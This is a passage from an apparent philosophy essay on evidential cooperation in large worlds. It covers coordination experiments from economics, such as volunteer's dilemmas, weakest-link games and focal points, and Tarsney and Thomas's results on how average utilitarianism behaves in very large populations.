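A more direct reply to DiGiovanni is to grant the point and calculate how much it matters. In Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. With $6, Alice can make one paperclip or six staples, while Bob can make one paperclip or one staple. Each thinks that following a deal makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. If there are only two of them, no deal works. A 10-point higher chance of six staples from Alice is worth 0.6 staples to Bob, so he would give up at most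 0.6 staples to make 0.6 paperclips for her. By the same calculation, those are worth 0.06 paperclips to Alice, who has to give up a whole paperclip to make the six staples.

Now suppose there are vast and equal numbers of agents like Alice and agents like Bob, and each has twice as much influence, 20 percentage points, over those who share her values. What Alice makes herself hardly matters any more. The main cost of cooperating is that other paperclip-lovers become more likely to give up paperclips too. If each of them gives up one paperclip and each staple-lover makes 2.5 paperclips instead of 2.5 staples, then, for each pair of agents,

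Alice gains 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 paperclips and loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2,

Bob gains 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 staples and loses 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

Both sides come out ahead, although each is less correlated with the other than with its own kind. Halving all the correlations would change nothing, because only their ratios matter. The deal works if

(Alice's influence on Bob's kind ÷ her influence on her own) × (Bob's influence on Alice's kind ÷ his influence on his own) × 6 > 1.

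The left side is ½ × ½ × 6 = 1.5. The 6 comes from Alice being six times as good at making staples as paperclips, while Bob is equally good at both.

So a great deal depends on what "much more correlated" means. If each side had only a tenth as much influence on the other as on its own kind, the 6 would have to be more than 100. If it had only a hundredth as much, the 6 would have to be more than 10,000. Nobody has measured these ratios. Finnveden also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's estimates, which is a strong assumption for agents who have never met.

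Treutlein finds something similar when two kinds of agent face diminishing returns. He shows that doubting whether agents with other values are similar enough to cooperate is equivalent to believing there are fewer of them. As confidence in that similarity falls, the gains from trade shrink roughly with the square of that confidence if utility is the square root of resources, and more slowly if utility is the logarithm of resources. In these examples, the gains disappear only when confidence reaches zero.

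Some defenders hope to strengthen the tie between agents' decisions by making the decision more abstract. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of answers to common objections, suggests that very different agents could all commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. They would be in similar positions when making that commitment, even if their later options had nothing in common. The list also reports Oesterheld's estimate that acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as multiplying the resources behind them by 1.5 to 5.

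A commenter on that list doubts that the commitment would carry over to later choices. Suppose you commit today, and next year you must decide whether to give up something you want for the sake of strangers' values. By then you know the details of your situation, so your choice is evidence about agents who face a similar choice with similar knowledge, but perhaps not about everyone who once made the same commitment. Human beings can't easily bind their future selves, so whether you make the commitment may be strongly correlated with whether others make it, even if whether you keep it is only weakly correlated with whether they do.

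If agents' decisions were correlated only with those of agents who share their values, total utilitarians could ignore ECL. Agents who each want one proof to exist would still have to coordinate with one another, and they would also have to predict what outsiders will do. When ten of them could each find a proof by giving up 0.05 units of utility, the best probability for each to work on it was 0.28. If there is a 50% chance that someone unconnected with them will prove the theorem, the best probability falls to about 0.23, and if that chance is 95% or more, none of them should work on it.

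## What people do when contributions depend on one another

People also have to guess how often others will do a job that needs doing only once. Economists have measured how well people solve this problem, mostly by paying volunteers to play short games. The results depend heavily on how the players' contributions combine.

### Adding up, best shot and weakest link

A public good benefits everyone in a group, whoever provides it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what people contribute. He described two other rules, best-shot, where only the largest contribution counts, and weakest-link, where only the smallest counts.

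Suppose that two people can each contribute 1 or nothing, and that they value the good in proportion to its amount.

| Rule | Both contribute | One contributes | Neither contributes | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best shot | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The best-shot rule applies when a group needs only one proof. Dikes around a low island follow the weakest-link rule because the sea comes in at the lowest section, so one careless owner can make everyone else's work worthless.

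*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) tested all three rules. When players moved one after another, their behaviour closely matched the theoretical predictions. When they chose simultaneously, as agents who can't observe one another must, they made only partial progress towards the ideal.

### When one volunteer is enough

In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced the volunteer's dilemma, in which one costly contribution benefits the whole group. *Let George Do It* notes that a large group seems to have an advantage, since one person's effort can benefit any number of people, but that each member also has more people to leave the job to.

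The usual prediction is an equilibrium in which everyone volunteers with the same probability. Players randomise only if volunteering and waiting are equally good, so the chance that nobody else volunteers must equal the cost of volunteering divided by the benefit. If the cost is half the benefit, that chance is 50% whatever the group's size. Each player is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, so the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 35% in a group of 3 to almost 50% in a group of 100.

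In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested this with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, who each played once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The table below shows the results for €5. Its last column gives the volunteering rate that would earn each player the most if everyone used it, which is the rate superrational players would choose.

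| Group size | Volunteered | Equilibrium | Best common rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 22% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 11% |
| 103 | 21% | 0.7% | 5% |

If everyone volunteers at the same rate, the rate that is best for them falls steeply as the group grows, but people volunteered about equally often in all the larger groups. In groups of three, people volunteered less often than would have been best for them, and a third of these groups had no volunteer. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid for something that one person could have provided.

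This excess was much less costly than having no volunteer. Members of the group of 103 earned about €8.90 on average, compared with the €5 they would have averaged in equilibrium and about €9.70 if everyone had volunteered at the best common rate. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer, whether volunteering cost €5 or €8. The higher cost had a clear negative effect only in groups of three, where the share with a volunteer fell from 67% to 41%.

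In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), groups of 2 to 12 people played the game 20 times. People volunteered less often in larger groups, but rounds without any volunteer became rarer as groups grew, whereas the equilibrium predicts that they become more common.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes the worse one, which pulls volunteering rates towards 50%. *Application* fits this model to their data and estimates that people volunteer 67% of the time in pairs and 20% of the time in groups of 12. The estimated chance that nobody volunteers therefore falls from 11% in pairs to 7% in groups of 12, whereas in equilibrium it would rise from 6% to 22%.

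Some people volunteered much more readily than others, and this model can't explain the full difference. Such differences can have the same effect on groups as each person deciding at random. If a fifth of a large population always volunteers and the rest never do, a group chosen at random from it is as likely to include a volunteer as a group whose members each volunteer with probability 1/5. But because nobody assigns the work, a group may still have several volunteers or none.

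Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, studied more than 2,000 people doing an ordinary online job, rating comments from an internet forum for hate speech. Most then had the chance to rate another 30 comments for their team, knowing that every member would get a €0.90 bonus if at least one of them did so. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. In a team of 300, more than 150 people therefore did the extra work, although one would have been enough to earn everyone the bonus.

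About 93% of the workers correctly remembered the size of their team afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it. They also didn't see the work as a pleasure. In a separate group, 68% agreed to continue when the bonus depended only on their own choice, compared with 27% when there was no bonus.

Workers underestimated how likely it was that someone else would volunteer. In teams of 30 and 300, this was practically certain, but they put the chance at about 70% on average. Even if the chance had been 70%, volunteering would have raised a worker's expected bonus by only €0.27, and the first set of comments had taken an average of 14.5 minutes.

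Workers who thought someone else was likely to volunteer were more willing to volunteer too. For someone who wants only the bonus, contributions are substitutes, so expecting another volunteer is a reason not to contribute. These workers instead behaved as if contributions were complements. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to look selfish, to themselves or their employer, when they expect others to help.

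Team size did matter in a further experiment, in which the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no importance beyond the money. Perhaps some of the original workers thought every additional set of ratings was useful. If so, their goal was partly additive, and their work was less redundant than it would have been if only the bonus mattered.

### When everyone has to contribute

The best-known weakest-link experiment comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives the details. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. A player's payoff in dollars was

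0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player gets $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, whatever the level, because working harder than the others wastes effort and working less hard lowers the minimum. All the players like the equilibrium at 7 best, so they have no conflict of interest.

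In groups of 14 to 16, players' first choices of effort varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had dropped to 1, the worst equilibrium for everyone. They understood the game well enough, since 84% chose 7 immediately when the experimenters made effort free. When effort became costly again, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds.

Pairs did much better if they stayed together, and 90% of those players reached 7 within seven rounds. When players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

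A short calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose you expect each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 gets you $1.30 if they all choose 7 and $0.10 if anyone chooses 1, while choosing 1 gets you $0.70 for certain. Choosing 7 makes sense only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them will. You therefore need to be 50% confident in a single partner, but about 95% confident in each of 14 others who choose independently.

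Superrational players would all choose 7 in the weakest-link game and would find the volunteer's dilemma harder. But large groups of real players nearly always found a volunteer, while in the weakest-link game they could not sustain high effort, apparently because players didn't trust so many others to do the same.

### Small conflicts and focal points

When Schelling asked students where they would meet a stranger in New York, their only reason to prefer one place to another was that the stranger might be there. In 2008, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich studied what happens when players prefer different options. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes their experiment. Two players each choose between two options, one of which has a label that stands out, and get paid only if they choose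 the same one. Players usually matched when both options paid them equally, but the label no longer helped them match when each option paid a different player slightly more.

*Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports that in some of these games, a difference of as little as 2% made players match less often than if they had chosen at random. This can happen if they ignore the label and think about who will give way. If a share s of players insists on their own favourite and the rest give way, two players match only when one insists and the other gives way, which has probability 2s(1 − s). This is at most 50%, and it is 42% if s is 30% or 70%.

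Isoni and colleagues ran their own experiment with 118 people at the University of East Anglia. Two players saw a table with two discs on it and each claimed one or more discs. If they claimed different discs, each received the value of the discs they claimed. If they claimed the same disc, both got nothing. In some games, each player had one disc on their own side of the table. In others, both discs were equally far from both players.

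The percentages below are the chances that two participants paired at random would succeed. In the games with conflict, both players value the same disc more highly.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Discs equally far away |
|---|---|---|
| £10 and £10 | 80% | 48% |
| £10 and £11, with conflict | 58% | 47% |
| £5 and £16, with conflict | 52% | 47% |
| £10 and £11, each player knows only their own values | 52% | 48% |
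| £10 and £11, neither knows which disc is worth more | 64% | 50% |

When each of two players has one disc nearby, both can follow the rule "take the disc nearer you" and end up with different discs. When both discs were worth £10, 86% of participants followed this rule. Without such a rule, participants did about as well as they would have by tossing coins.

Comparing the first two rows helps separate the effect of conflict from that of non-additivity. For the choice between the near disc and the far one, each player's interaction term is 10 + 10 = +20 in the first game and 10 + 11 = +21 in the second. The value of one player's choice therefore depends on the other's almost equally in both games, but the chance of success falls from 80% in the first to 58% in the second. The second game has the structure of Bach or Stravinsky, while the first is closer to a case where two agents share a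 compromise utility function and only have to decide who does what.

When the discs were worth £10 and £11, only 42% of players who claimed a single disc claimed the £11 one, so the failures weren't mainly due to greed. Players took the near disc less often when it was worth more, presumably because many expected the other player to want it or tried to avoid a clash. When the discs were worth £5 and £16, 54% claimed the £16 one.

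Players who knew only their own values for the discs did slightly worse than players who knew both players' values. Isoni and colleagues had expected players to rely more on the discs' positions when they couldn't tell whether their interests conflicted. Instead, many claimed the disc that was worth more to them, although the other player couldn't know which one it was. If everybody did this, they would succeed only half the time.

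In the last row of the table, neither player knows which disc is worth more. Both discs have an expected value of £10.50 to each player, so the players have no more reason to disagree than in the £10 game, yet they succeeded only 64% of the time. Knowing that a conflict was possible may have discouraged some of them from following the obvious rule. A compromise utility function removes the conflict, but agents who suspect that others are still favouring their own values might have similar trouble coordinating.

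Common interests didn't guarantee success either. In another version, both players got £11 if each took the far disc and £10 if each took the near one. They succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 66% when neither disc was nearer. The focal point lowered the success rate because it drew some players towards the worse equilibrium. With £5 and £16, the rates were 73% and 77%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

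### Finding the odd one out

People don't reliably notice focal points that depend only on payoffs, like the single lever worth 0.9 among nine worth 1. In one of Faillo and colleagues' games, two players had to match on one of three options, which paid them 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 each. The first two are mirror images, so only the third stands out, and 69% chose it. When the third option paid 9 and 8 instead, only 5.6% chose it, even though it was still the only option without a mirror image.

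The third option was still the best one to aim for, because players who both choose it get at least 8 each, while players who choose at random between the first two match half the time and average 4.75 each. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to look for what is best for the group when it also gives them more equal payoffs, and less likely when another outcome would be better for both.

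Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the lever game. Players who chose the same option each received 10 if it was one of the first four and 9 if it was the fifth. Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the fifth option, but players in Nottingham chose all five about equally often. The Amsterdam players had been playing other games in which the odd one out was the natural answer, which may have prompted them to choose it here. If so, even a focal point built into the payoffs can depend on the players' recent experience.

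### Help that distant agents would lack

People can overcome many of these problems when they know one another or can choose their partners. The economist Chris Starmer and co-authors measured how close-knit real groups were and then had them play weakest-link games. Close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria, and this held up in a preregistered replication. This seems to have been mainly because members expected more of one another, rather than because they cared more about one another's earnings.

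Arno Riedl and co-authors let players choose whom to interact with. Even large groups then reached the highest effort, because hard-working players excluded those who contributed less until they improved. Total earnings were 40% to 60% higher than when players couldn't choose. Civilisations that never make contact can't see who is contributing too little, and they get no later rounds in which to respond. The first choices in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, which varied widely, are therefore more relevant to them than what players did after learning from earlier rounds.

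The experiments also pay each player separately. Someone who volunteers in a group of 100 may be poor at guessing what others will do, or may want 99 strangers to have €10. The choice looks the same either way, so it doesn't show how well people would coordinate if they had adopted a common goal.

Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, reports an experiment that gave players very little to guide their choices. Each of 168 participants chose €27, €30 or €33 and could receive that amount only if their partner chose a different one. In the symmetric equilibrium, players choose the three amounts 26%, 34% and 40% of the time, while the participants chose them 31%, 21% and 48% of the time. At those rates, they would choose a different amount from a random partner about 63% of the time, compared with 66% in equilibrium, so departing from equilibrium cost them little.

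Predicting those choices was much harder. Wolff asked 80 experimental economists what pattern they expected, and only 16 predicted that the middle amount would be the least popular and the highest the most popular. The largest group, 32 of them, expected the middle amount to be the most popular. These economists knew far more about the participants than a civilisation could know about partners it will never observe.

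## Does the problem fade in a very large world?

Distant agents may not need to predict one another as much if the world is very large. In the earlier two-region examples, an average utilitarian couldn't tell whether new people in one region would raise the average without knowing what the other region did. In a world of a trillion people, neither region's choice would noticeably change the average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when a choice leaves enough people unaffected, average utilitarians and many others with non-additive values rank the options as someone with additive values would. They credit Carl Shulman with sketching a similar argument in a 2014 blog post.

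### How an average comes to act like a sum

Suppose N people beyond your influence have average welfare z, and you can add m people with average welfare w. As before, this changes the overall average by

m(w − z) / (N + m).

If N is much larger than m, the denominator is close to N whichever option you choose, so you only have to compare the numerators, m(w − z). These are the values that critical-level utilitarianism assigns when its critical level is z. As N grows, the effects on the average all shrink in nearly the same proportion, so the ranking of the options stops changing.

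Tarsney and Thomas call this convergence and define it for background populations of a given type, such as all those with average welfare z. One theory converges with another if, for any options X and Y, whenever X is better than Y under the second theory, it is also better under the first once the background is large enough. They also require that, with a large enough background, the theories agree as closely as you like about how large one difference in value is compared with another. Agents choosing between gambles need this further agreement.

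How large the background must be depends on the options. Let |X| and |Y| be the numbers of people outside the background under each option, and let V be critical-level value. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), average utilitarians also prefer X when

N > (|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

In the earlier example, ten billion people had welfare 1, and the choice was between raising them all to 2 and creating n new people at 1.5. With nobody else in the world, average utilitarians never create the new people, whatever n is. Now suppose n is ten billion and there is also a background population with average welfare 0. Total welfare is 10 + 15 = 25 billion if the new people are created and 20 billion if the existing people are raised to 2. The two options give the same average, 0.5, when the background population is (20 × 20 − 10 × 25)/5 = 30 billion. Above that threshold, average utilitarians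 prefer to create the new people. With a background population of 100 billion, for example, creating them gives an average of 0.21 and raising welfare gives 0.18.

The average welfare of the background still matters. If it is 1 instead of 0, each new person counts for only 0.5, and creating them is better only if there are more than 20 billion of them. If it is above 1.5, creating them makes the world worse.

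Someone helping an average utilitarian in a very large world can therefore ignore what any particular region does, but needs an estimate of z. Helpers who estimate z at 0 would want to create lives at welfare 3, while helpers who estimate it at 5 would want to avoid creating them. If helpers can agree on z, Treutlein could include average utilitarians in his additive models by treating them as critical-level utilitarians.

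A large world also eases the problem for some kinds of diminishing returns. When Bob's returns diminished on his and Alice's combined spending, Alice had to predict how much he would spend to know what her help was worth to him. But if other civilisations already spend a million units on Bob's goal, another unit from Alice is worth about 0.0007 to him whether he spends 3 units himself or 5.

### Equality and rank

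Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other theories. On variable value views, more people make a good world better, but each addition matters less as the population grows. These views converge with the same critical-level theory that average utilitarianism does. They have no general threshold, because a variable value view can stay close to total utilitarianism up to any given population size.

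Many egalitarian views also converge with additive theories, but which additive theory they converge with depends on the whole distribution of background welfare. Suppose someone values total welfare minus a penalty for inequality, equal to the population size times a quarter of the average welfare gap between two people. Half of a huge background population has welfare 0 and the other half has 10. One more unit of welfare for someone below 0 is worth 1.5, because it also narrows the gap between her and everyone in the background. For someone between 0 and 10 it is worth 1, because it narrows half the gaps and widens the others. For someone above 10 it is worth only 0.5.

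The main exception is a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person's welfare a fixed fraction of the weight given to the previous person's. In a large world, this theory gives almost absolute priority to people who are slightly worse off. If enough people already have welfare 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. Tarsney and Thomas also show that adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background population, can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives would compensate, which they say "seems crazy".

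### How large the background is

The theorem has practical consequences only if real background populations are large enough. Tarsney and Thomas give these estimates.

| Population | Number |
|---|---|
| Humans alive today | Under 10¹⁰ |
| Humans who have ever lived | About 10¹¹ |
| Mammals since the dinosaurs died out | At least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| The same mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons | About 10¹³ |
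| Vertebrates over the last 500 million years | At least 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Future humans, if ten billion live at a time for a billion years | About 10¹⁷ |
| Future lives, if our descendants settle space and create digital minds | Perhaps 10⁵² |

The figure for mammals assumes that 100 billion were alive at any time and that a tenth died each year for 66 million years. Even with the weights, it is a thousand times the number of people alive now. None of the estimates for Earth's past comes close to 10⁵², but the universe seems to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of it should therefore be in the background. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this step, since nobody has found life elsewhere.

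They are even less sure about the critical level. If the background consists mostly of small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. If it consists mostly of advanced civilisations, the average could be almost anything.

Average utilitarians could try to shrink the background by counting only people whom their choices might still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply with an example of two agents who both do this and choose one after the other. The first can create a person at welfare 0, who will be dead when the second chooses, or a person at −1, who will still be alive. The second can then create three people at 5 or one at 6.

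If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second ignores that person and creates one at 6, which gives the first an average of 3. If the first creates the person at −1, the second does better by creating three at 5, and the average is 3.5. The first agent therefore creates the person at −1. But both agents would prefer the person at 0 followed by three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for the first agent and 5 for the second.

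Kalle Grill proposes adding up the average welfare of each generation, a view that Tarsney and colleagues criticise. His proposal also shrinks the background, because only people in the same generation affect what a new life is worth. Someone who counts only the people she might affect also has no reason to take part in ECL, because she gains nothing when civilisations beyond her reach serve her values.

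Because average utilitarians' choices depend on the background population, others can manipulate them by changing it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, who can exchange messages but nothing else. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of creatures with welfare close to zero and send proof. This brings the critical level close to zero, so the average utilitarians start acting like total utilitarians. This kind of pressure works only between civilisations that can communicate.

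### The price of preventing a catastrophe

Average utilitarians might seem to have little reason to care whether humanity survives for a very long time, because extra people change the average little once many people have lived. Tarsney and Thomas test this by asking how much welfare the present generation should give up to slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe that prevents most future lives.

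In the example, 10¹⁰ people are alive now at welfare 1, and 10¹⁷ more will live at welfare 2 if there is no catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 50%, and the background population has average welfare 0. The table gives the sacrifice per living person that would be worth making to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

| Background population | Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism |
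|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 | 0.02 |
| 10¹³ | 0.000004 | 0.02 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With no background, the future population is so large that it determines the average almost by itself, and making it ten times larger would change very little. With a background of 10¹³, preventing the catastrophe matters 2,000 times more, but its importance depends on the size of the background and still hardly at all on the size of the future population. The two theories agree only when the background is much larger than the future population. Earth's past mammals, if weighted, would be too few to make the background that large, but its past vertebrates, counted equally, would be enough.

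### Not knowing how large the world is

These calculations assume that the size of the background is known. If it isn't, an average utilitarian who maximises expected value will give far more weight to the possibility that the world is small, because she can change the average much more in a small world.

Tarsney (2021) gives an extreme case of this in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*. Ava is an average utilitarian who thinks there is a one in a billion chance that she is the only being who exists, and that otherwise there are 10¹⁸ others. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. Helping them would raise the average by 10⁶/10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹². Taking the unit for herself has an expected value of about 10⁻⁹, since it would raise the average by one unit if she were alone. As an average utilitarian, Ava should therefore take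 the unit for herself, although she is almost certain that helping the others would do a million times more good.

Ignoring tiny probabilities would help Ava, but small worlds needn't be so improbable. Suppose an average utilitarian gives a 1% chance to a world of 10²⁰ beings and a 99% chance to a world of 10⁵⁰. The same benefit to one person matters 10³⁰ times more in the smaller world, or about 10²⁸ times more after weighting by probability. Oesterheld notes that average utilitarians may have reason to act as though the universe were small, whereas the possibility of a large universe matters more to most people considering ECL.

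One reply is that your own existence is evidence for a large population, because a world with more people has more chances to include you. On this view, you should multiply the probability of each world by the number of people in it. An average utilitarian's influence on the average is roughly one divided by that number, so the two factors cancel and small worlds no longer dominate. But the same reasoning would make you almost certain that the universe is enormous before you looked at astronomical evidence, which many people find hard to accept.

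Except under solipsism, even the small worlds in these examples include Earth's past animals. These animals far outnumber the individuals that most human choices affect, so average utilitarians could still treat everyday contributions as nearly additive. This approximation is less secure for choices that affect astronomical numbers of future people, because a background population of 10¹⁸ might be too small.

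### One proof among ten thousand regions

For an agent who wants at least one proof of a theorem, a larger world makes any one region's help almost worthless. If 10,000 regions each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a proof, a proof found in your region has about a 0.005% chance of being the only one. Doubling the number of regions would halve your effect on an average across regions but divide the expected value of your proof by about 22,000.

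If the background already contains a proof, this agent is indifferent between all your options, and a larger world is more likely to contain one. Her values therefore converge only with a theory on which no option is better than any other. Tarsney and Thomas point out that every theory trivially converges with that one, so you can't use the result to decide how to help her. The same is true of biodiversity if its value comes from features such as flight or song, since a very large world probably has them all already.

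Forgetting about the theorem and doing something more useful is a good choice only if enough others don't do the same. If all 10,000 regions make this choice, there will be no proof, although the probability of one would have been more than 99.99% if they had all tried. They would do better to randomise. If each region tried with a probability of 30%, the chance of a proof would still be about 95%.

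### When many regions choose as you do

The regions in this example go wrong because each treats the others' actions as fixed when all of them are making the same choice. Average utilitarians face a similar difficulty with the convergence theorem. The theorem requires a background that stays the same whichever option you choose, but superrational agents treat their choices as evidence about what happens in many other places. The regions that choose as you do can't be part of the background, and together they may change the average a great deal.

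Suppose there are n regions, each with 10 people at welfare 4, and each can add 10 people at welfare 8. One region acting alone raises the average by 40/(10n + 10) = 4/(n + 1). Multiplying this by n gives a predicted rise of almost 4 when n is large. But if every region adds its 10 people, the average is 6, as it was with two regions, so the true rise is only 2. The prediction is almost twice the true rise because it compares all the new people with an average of 4, although the average rises as they arrive.

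This error can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose each region could instead raise its own 10 people from 4 to 7. With a critical level of 4, adding people is worth 10 × 4 = 40 and raising welfare is worth 10 × 3 = 30, so each region adds people. The average is then 6, but it would have been 7 if they had all raised welfare.

How much this matters depends on the share of regions that choose as you do. In the table below, the other regions do nothing.

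| Share that choose as you do | Average if they add people | Average if they raise welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 7 |
| Half | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| One third | 5 | 5 |
| One tenth | 4.36 | 4.30 |
| One in 10,000 | 4.0004 | 4.0003 |

Adding people is better only if the share is below one third. Tarsney and Thomas's threshold gives the same answer if only the other regions count as background. The theorem therefore still holds for superrational agents, but they have to apply it to everyone who chooses as they do, taken together.

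The best defence of convergence is that this group may be a very small part of the world. Oesterheld illustrated ECL by supposing that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, which corresponds to the last row of the table. The group could still include a vast number of agents, as ECL requires. Much of the background may also consist of animals that never face such choices. If the group is that small a part of the world, even its combined effect on the average is small, and its members can safely add up their separate contributions.

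However, the 99.99% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real share. Even if it is tiny, average utilitarians have to account for what independent agents do, because the critical level should be the average after those agents have acted. If all the other regions will add people independently, the critical level is 6. Adding 10 people at welfare 8 is then worth 20, and raising your own people's welfare is still worth 30. You have to predict the resulting average, but not what each region will do.

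### Infinitely many people

Tarsney and Thomas prove their results for finite populations. Oesterheld's calculations also assume finitely many agents, although he notes that most multiverse theories involve infinitely many. An infinite background population might seem ideal for convergence, because no finite group could change its average. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if two infinite populations differ in only finitely many lives, we could use the additive theory to compare those lives.

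An infinite population may have no definite average. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 0 and infinitely many have welfare 10. If you count them alternately, the average approaches 5. If you count two people at 0 for each person at 10, it approaches 3.33, and you still count everyone eventually. An average utilitarian who can create people at welfare 4 needs to know which of these averages is the critical level.

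Infinite populations are a problem for total utilitarians too. Nick Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* points out that in a finite world, total utilitarians can judge an act by the absolute difference it makes. If a hundred thousand other planets had their own holocausts, the one on Earth would still have added an enormous amount of suffering. But if the universe already contains infinite amounts of happiness and suffering, adding a finite amount of either doesn't change the totals.

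Superrationality makes Tarsney and Thomas's suggestion harder to use. In an infinite universe, your choice could be evidence about what infinitely many others choose, and your options would then differ in infinitely many lives. Oesterheld is unsure whether this makes the problem worse or is a step towards solving it, but he expects a solution to preserve most conclusions from the finite case. For average utilitarians, a solution would also have to specify the order in which to count people.
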